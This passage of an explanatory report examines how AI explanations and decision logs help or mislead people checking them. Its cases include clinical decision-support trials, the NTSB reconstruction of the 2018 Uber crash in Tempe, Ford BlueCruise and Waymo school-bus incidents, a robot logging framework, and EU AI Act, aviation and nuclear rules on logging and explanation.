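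A later version of the tool flags possible errors by severity without needing a request. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with this version, over 39,849 visits. Several co-authors work for OpenAI, which makes the underlying model. In a later randomised trial with more than 9,600 patients, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it, a difference that ReachMD describes as not statistically significant.

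### When a trace makes checking easier

A trace saves effort only if checking it is easier than doing the task again. Checking a marked spot on a mammogram is easier than reading the whole image, but a radiologist has to search the whole image to check a report that it is clear. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, the case descriptions averaged 55 words and the step-by-step explanations 189, so reading the explanation took longer than rereading the case, although the harder part of the task was interpreting the scans.

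Busy clinicians may not read long explanations. The Kenyan clinics added a one-paragraph version after staff complained about the length of the original. Obong'o and colleagues found that the short version accounted for 61% of uses and the long one for 15%. A shorter text is easier to read but leaves out reasons that a clinician might have questioned. Clinicians rated 31% of the responses, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive, but the ratings are little evidence of whether anyone checked the advice.

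A cited guideline is easy to look up, but deciding whether it applies to the patient takes medical judgement. Someone who only checks that the guideline contains the recommended dose will accept a wrong answer with a genuine source, such as an adult dose for a child.

AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study of chest images in which better-written reasons made people less likely to reject correct suggestions but more likely to accept wrong ones. Expert readers accepted fewer wrong suggestions, and expertise protected people more than the model's confidence did. In Kenya, GPT-4o sometimes called an oxygen saturation of 95% abnormal. A clinician who knows that Nairobi is about 1,800 metres above sea level can dismiss this, but someone who doesn't might order more tests. The Pakistani doctors' training in AI could not supply this kind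 of medical knowledge.

Readers may also benefit from a warning about which answers to check. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, again with deliberate errors in three. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light may be less effective in practice, because inserted errors could be easier for other models to spot than mistakes that all the models tend to make.

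All the readers in these experiments assessed medical cases. Researchers could test engineers the same way by inserting false causes into some rows of a hazard worksheet and counting how many the engineers catch with and without the model's reasons.

### When a false trace is worse than none

A plausible but unfaithful trace can make an answer seem better supported than it is. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses, and a referring doctor and an AI system are each right 80% of the time. If they judge independently, both are right in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. When they agree, the chance that they are right is therefore

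0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) ≈ 94%

If the AI copied the referring doctor, their agreement adds no evidence and the chance is still 80%. An explanation that cites only the patient's cough and temperature suggests that the AI judged independently, so the hospital doctor may be 94% confident when she should be 80% confident. If the AI gave no explanation, she could still wonder where its answer came from. A faithful explanation would show that the AI had copied the referring doctor.

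The experiments support only part of this argument. The chest imaging study found that better-written reasons increased acceptance of wrong suggestions, and *AI Consilium* cites another study in which explanations containing errors still increased physicians' agreement with the diagnosis shown. Neither result isolates the effect of unfaithful explanations, because an explanation of a wrong answer can still be faithful.

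*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a more direct test, in which clinicians chose insulin doses in ten cases. They chose first on their own, then with the AI's recommended dose, and finally with an explanation that the researchers had secretly scrambled by shuffling which patient features went with which contributions. Experts had checked that the scrambled items did not match any plausible clinical situation, even a rare one, so a careful clinician could recognise the explanations as nonsense. The test therefore did not cover false explanations that make sense, which are more dangerous.

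To measure that danger, researchers could plant a hint that leads a model to a wrong answer, so that they know the real cause of the error. They could then show the same answer to three groups of doctors: one with no trace, one with a trace that mentions the hint, and one with a plausible trace that omits it. If the third group accepted the wrong answer more often than the first, the unfaithful trace would have done harm. None of the experiments described here made this comparison, so the claim that an unfaithful trace can be worse than none rests mainly on reasoning.

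## Records of deployed systems

Investigators of a real accident have to work from what the system recorded, which its developers chose long before the accident. They cannot add a comparison group or plant a hint. One of the most detailed public examples is the log of an Uber test car that killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk.

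### The last six seconds in Tempe

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates transport accidents but does not assign blame. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from data that the car's driving software recorded.

The software labelled every object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from a goal that depended on the label and from the object's earlier positions, called its tracking history. A vehicle's usual goal was to continue along its lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the software ignored its tracking history from before the change.

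| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
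| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

The woman was moving from left to right throughout, but the system did not predict that she would enter the car's path until the last 1.5 seconds. For example, three readings taken one second apart might place a pedestrian 6, 4.5 and 3 metres to the left of a car's lane. A program that keeps all three can predict that the pedestrian will reach the lane in two seconds. If it keeps only the last reading, it treats the pedestrian as a stationary object 3 metres away.

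At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the woman to the right. By 1.2 seconds, she was too far into the lane for that plan to work, and the software detected an emergency. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in emergencies, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. The software gave the operator no warning during that second. It then sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, as it was not designed to brake hard just to soften a collision it could not prevent. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

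The one-second pause looks like the worst fault, but the recorded figures suggest that removing it alone would have changed little. The software also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 m/s² per second. Over 1.2 seconds, braking at that limit removes

½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 m/s

or about 8 mph. The car was travelling at 43 mph when the emergency began, so it would still have hit her at about 35 mph. The larger failure was that the software recognised the danger so late.

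### What the log settled

The log shows that radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away, and that the system reported no sensor failures. This rules out the explanation that the car's sensors missed her. Together, the log and Uber's account of the design also show that the system repeatedly discarded its record of her movement as its label for her changed, and that the software did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

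Uber corrected these faults before it resumed road tests in December 2018. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the new software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, no longer held back braking, and let braking build up four times as fast. Uber also stopped switching off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking. Volvo, which made the car, simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement and found that this braking would have avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked ideally.

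The operator told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's log showed no interaction during the last 19 minutes. Her phone had been streaming a video, and a camera inside the car showed her looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. It calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time.

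### Why nobody can explain the labels

The log does not show why the software classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle. The NTSB writes at one point that the system never classified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk. Elsewhere in the same document, the NTSB explains that the software could identify such people as pedestrians but did not give them a goal. The crosswalk rule therefore explains the missing path better than it explains the wrong labels.

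The classifier may have mislabeled the pedestrian because of the bicycle at her side, or because the training data contained too few people pushing bicycles at night. Readers can't tell which from the published timeline. It gives the label chosen at each moment but no score for "pedestrian", so it doesn't show whether the correct label was ever close to being chosen.

Uber had the recorded sensor data and ran a September 2018 version of its software on them. The company reported that the new version labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. This is useful evidence about the repair, although it comes from the company whose car killed her. It doesn't explain the original error, because the new version contained many changes.

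Running the old version on altered data, for instance with the bicycle removed, would have been a more informative test. If the label had then changed to "pedestrian" and stayed there, the bicycle would have been part of the cause. The NTSB's account of the vehicle's automation describes no such test, though a log that includes raw inputs and the exact software version makes one possible.

### Later investigations with thinner records

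Cars sold to the public may record much less than Uber's prototype, which was full of recording equipment. Two fatal crashes in 2024 showed this. In San Antonio and Philadelphia, Ford Mustang Mach-E cars ran into stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph while Ford's BlueCruise system controlled their steering and speed. BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways but requires them to keep watching the road. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) found no record of the drivers or the cars braking or steering to avoid the collisions.

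Design documents partly explain this. Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control is designed to ignore vehicles that its sensors have never detected moving, because signs and bridges could otherwise trigger sudden braking. Uber had held back braking for a similar reason. Automatic emergency braking was a separate function, and Ford said it would not expect current systems to have enough confidence to react in these conditions.

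By design, none of the car's recorders in the Philadelphia crash stored whether an optional Ford speed-limit feature was on or which limit it had detected. The feature reads speed limits and lets the driver set the cruise speed up to 20 mph above them. The car was doing 72 mph in a work zone where the limit had been reduced from 55 to 45 mph. If the feature was on and had read the limit as 45 mph, the highest cruise speed would have been 65 mph. The car's speed is therefore consistent with the feature being off, or with it being on and still using the old limit of 55 mph, which would have allowed 75 mph. Without the missing data, it is unclear whether the remedy is to change when the feature must be on or to improve how it reads signs.

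No US federal rule required Ford to record this. In a letter to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, the NTSB listed the lack of such a rule among the safety issues. The NTSB wants new cars with partial automation to record whether each system was available and engaged, what alerts it gave and what faults occurred. These records would have helped in Philadelphia, but the NTSB doesn't specifically mention object labels or confidence scores, so a car could record everything listed and still leave investigators with less than they had in Tempe. Ford replied that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*).

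A case from Austin, Texas, shows why a log should also include what people did. On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt.

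The recorded exchange shows that a remote assistant gave the software the wrong answer. Without it, investigators might have concluded from the car's movements that the software had failed to recognise the bus. The software was still flawed in relying on one remote answer when it was uncertain, but Waymo needs to examine its assistants' training and camera views as well as its classifier.

In December 2025, Waymo announced a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles after reports of its cars passing stopped school buses. NHTSA opened a further inquiry into 2,895 vehicles in November 2026, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Chen (2026), in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, writes that the agency questions whether the recall worked. To answer that, investigators need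 to know which software version each car was running at the time of each violation.

### What a useful log contains

These cases suggest what developers should record for each decision:

| Entry | What it allows investigators to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs | Run the decision again, with or without changes | Uber's rerun of the Tempe sensor data |
| Versions of the software, model and training data | Find other systems with the same fault and check whether an update fixed it | Waymo's recall |
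| Settings | Separate a disabled function from one that failed | Ford's missing speed-limit setting |
| Intermediate outputs | Find the step that went wrong | Labels and predicted paths in Tempe |
| Confidence | Distinguish a narrow error from a firm one | Absent from the published Tempe timeline |
| Alternatives | See what the system considered and rejected | The abandoned plan to steer right in Tempe |
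| Human actions | Separate a person's mistake from the system's | The remote assistant's "No" in Austin |

Few of these entries contain reasons, which is the difference between a log and a trace. Some designs try to record both. Temel (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots*, proposes a framework called TRACE that divides a robot's work into four layers and records the output of each:

1. The perception layer turns sensor readings into objects, each with a position, a confidence for every possible label and a list of the sensors that contributed.
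2. The belief layer estimates things that the sensors can't measure directly, such as the risk of a collision, and links each estimate to the objects behind it.
3. The action layer chooses a command and records the alternatives, the reason for the choice and the conditions under which it would have chosen differently.
4. The verification layer compares what the robot did with what it intended and adds a timestamp.

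In one simulated case, a warehouse robot stopped for a worker. The recorded reason was "Pedestrian detected at 1.5m with collision risk 0.70." According to the record, the robot would have slowed down instead if the distance had been at least 2 metres, and carried on if the risk had been below 0.2.

This reason is much more trustworthy than the sentences that driving models generate about their own manoeuvres, because it comes from the layer that chose the command. A tester can also check it by changing the distance or the risk and running that layer again. But the action layer receives "pedestrian" as a finished label. If a deep neural network in the perception layer produced the label, the record shows which sensor contributed, and with what weight, but not what in the data led to that label. In Tempe, a TRACE record could have correctly shown that the car kept going because the software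 had classified an object as a bicycle travelling along the next lane, but investigators would still not have known why it classified the object that way.

Temel tested TRACE on 500 simulated decisions and reports that 98.1% could be fully reconstructed, meaning that the record contained the action, the alternatives and a reason. The test did not check whether the reasons were true, so a robot that recorded a false reason every time could still score 100%. Temel also reports that 23 of the 500 records were incomplete, which would make the figure 95.4%. Either figure depends largely on the failure rates that Temel built into the simulation, such as a 2% chance that a reason would be cut short. Temel estimated the scores for rival methods without running them, and no investigators have tried using the records.

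Storage also limits what can be kept. At ten decisions a second and 2 to 5 kilobytes per decision, one robot would produce 1.7 to 4.2 gigabytes a day, and 100,000 robots would produce more than 30 million gigabytes in six months. Even then, a record of 2 to 5 kilobytes is too small to hold the raw camera images and laser scans needed for a rerun like Uber's. Temel suggests keeping full records of all decisions for 24 hours, then keeping them only for flagged decisions and summarising the rest. However, a system may flag only what it recognises as unusual. In Tempe, the software treated the situation as routine until 1.2 seconds before impact, and the decisions that mattered most came earlier. A crash would prompt someone to save the full records in time, but if nobody noticed a near miss, its unflagged decisions would be kept only as summaries.

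### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, places most of its duties on systems that it classes as high-risk. Four articles bear directly on accuracy and traceability:

| Article | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 12: logging | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor its operation | Which events and fields to record, except for remote biometric identification |
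| 13: information for users | Instructions must state the system's accuracy and known risks, and users must be able to interpret its output | How much explanation users need for that |
| 15: accuracy | Accuracy must be appropriate and consistent, and the instructions must declare its level and how the provider measured it | What level is appropriate |
| 86: explanation of individual decisions | People whom a decision seriously affects can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the decision's main elements | How anyone should check that the explanation is true |

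An inspector can check whether a log exists and whether the instructions contain accuracy figures. Checking whether an explanation is faithful is much harder, and none of the four articles sets a test for it. Suppose an emergency department uses software to decide who is seen first, and a patient who waited too long asks why. The hospital might reply that the software gave her a low priority because her pulse and temperature were normal, and that a nurse confirmed it. That reply sounds clear and meaningful, but if the software had actually relied on her age, it would be false, and the hospital might not know. A court could decide that a false explanation is not meaningful, so Article 86 may prove stricter than its wording suggests.

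Article 86 also has a narrow scope. It covers uses that the Act lists in an annex, such as emergency triage, but excludes critical infrastructure, such as power and water supply, and software that is high-risk because it is part of a regulated medical device. If such software rated a woman's mammogram as low-risk, she would have no right under Article 86 to learn why.

Temel argues that TRACE's records would satisfy Article 12 and would help users interpret a robot's output, as Article 13 requires. They probably would, but Article 12 requires less than TRACE provides. A log without reasons, like the sepsis software's entry for 03:10, could comply if it recorded the events needed to monitor the system. Companies must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period.

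The duties for high-risk systems in Articles 12, 13 and 15 do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the annex and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter but also covers only high-risk systems. The Act leaves cars and aircraft largely to sector-specific laws, so Article 12 would not directly apply to a car like Uber's.

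### Aviation and nuclear power

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) addresses explanations in more detail than the AI Act does. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. It distinguishes explanations for the crew, who need them in time to act, from those for engineers and investigators. Under this non-binding guidance, developers should record the operational data needed to explain a system's behaviour after a flight, measure how well the learned component performs, and control the data used to train it. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which build on the concept paper.

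Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) regulates AI through its general rules for nuclear sites, which set goals and let the operator choose how to meet them. The operator must show in a written safety case that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. For software important to safety, ONR expects evidence that the developers followed good practice and, separately, independent checks of the finished product. In 2024, ONR and the Canadian and US nuclear regulators published principles for AI, under which the necessary precautions depend on the consequences of a failure and on how independently the system acts.

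An operator could in principle meet these expectations with an opaque network, for example by limiting the network's task and placing a simple, well-tested protection system behind it. ONR would examine the evidence that the whole arrangement is safe, which could include a faithful explanation of each output but would not have to.

The standard nuclear site licence requires operators to keep the records it demands for 30 years, unless the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) approves another period. To find out in 2056 why a neural network did not respond to a rising pressure in 2026, investigators would need its exact weights and a computer that can still run them, as well as the log.
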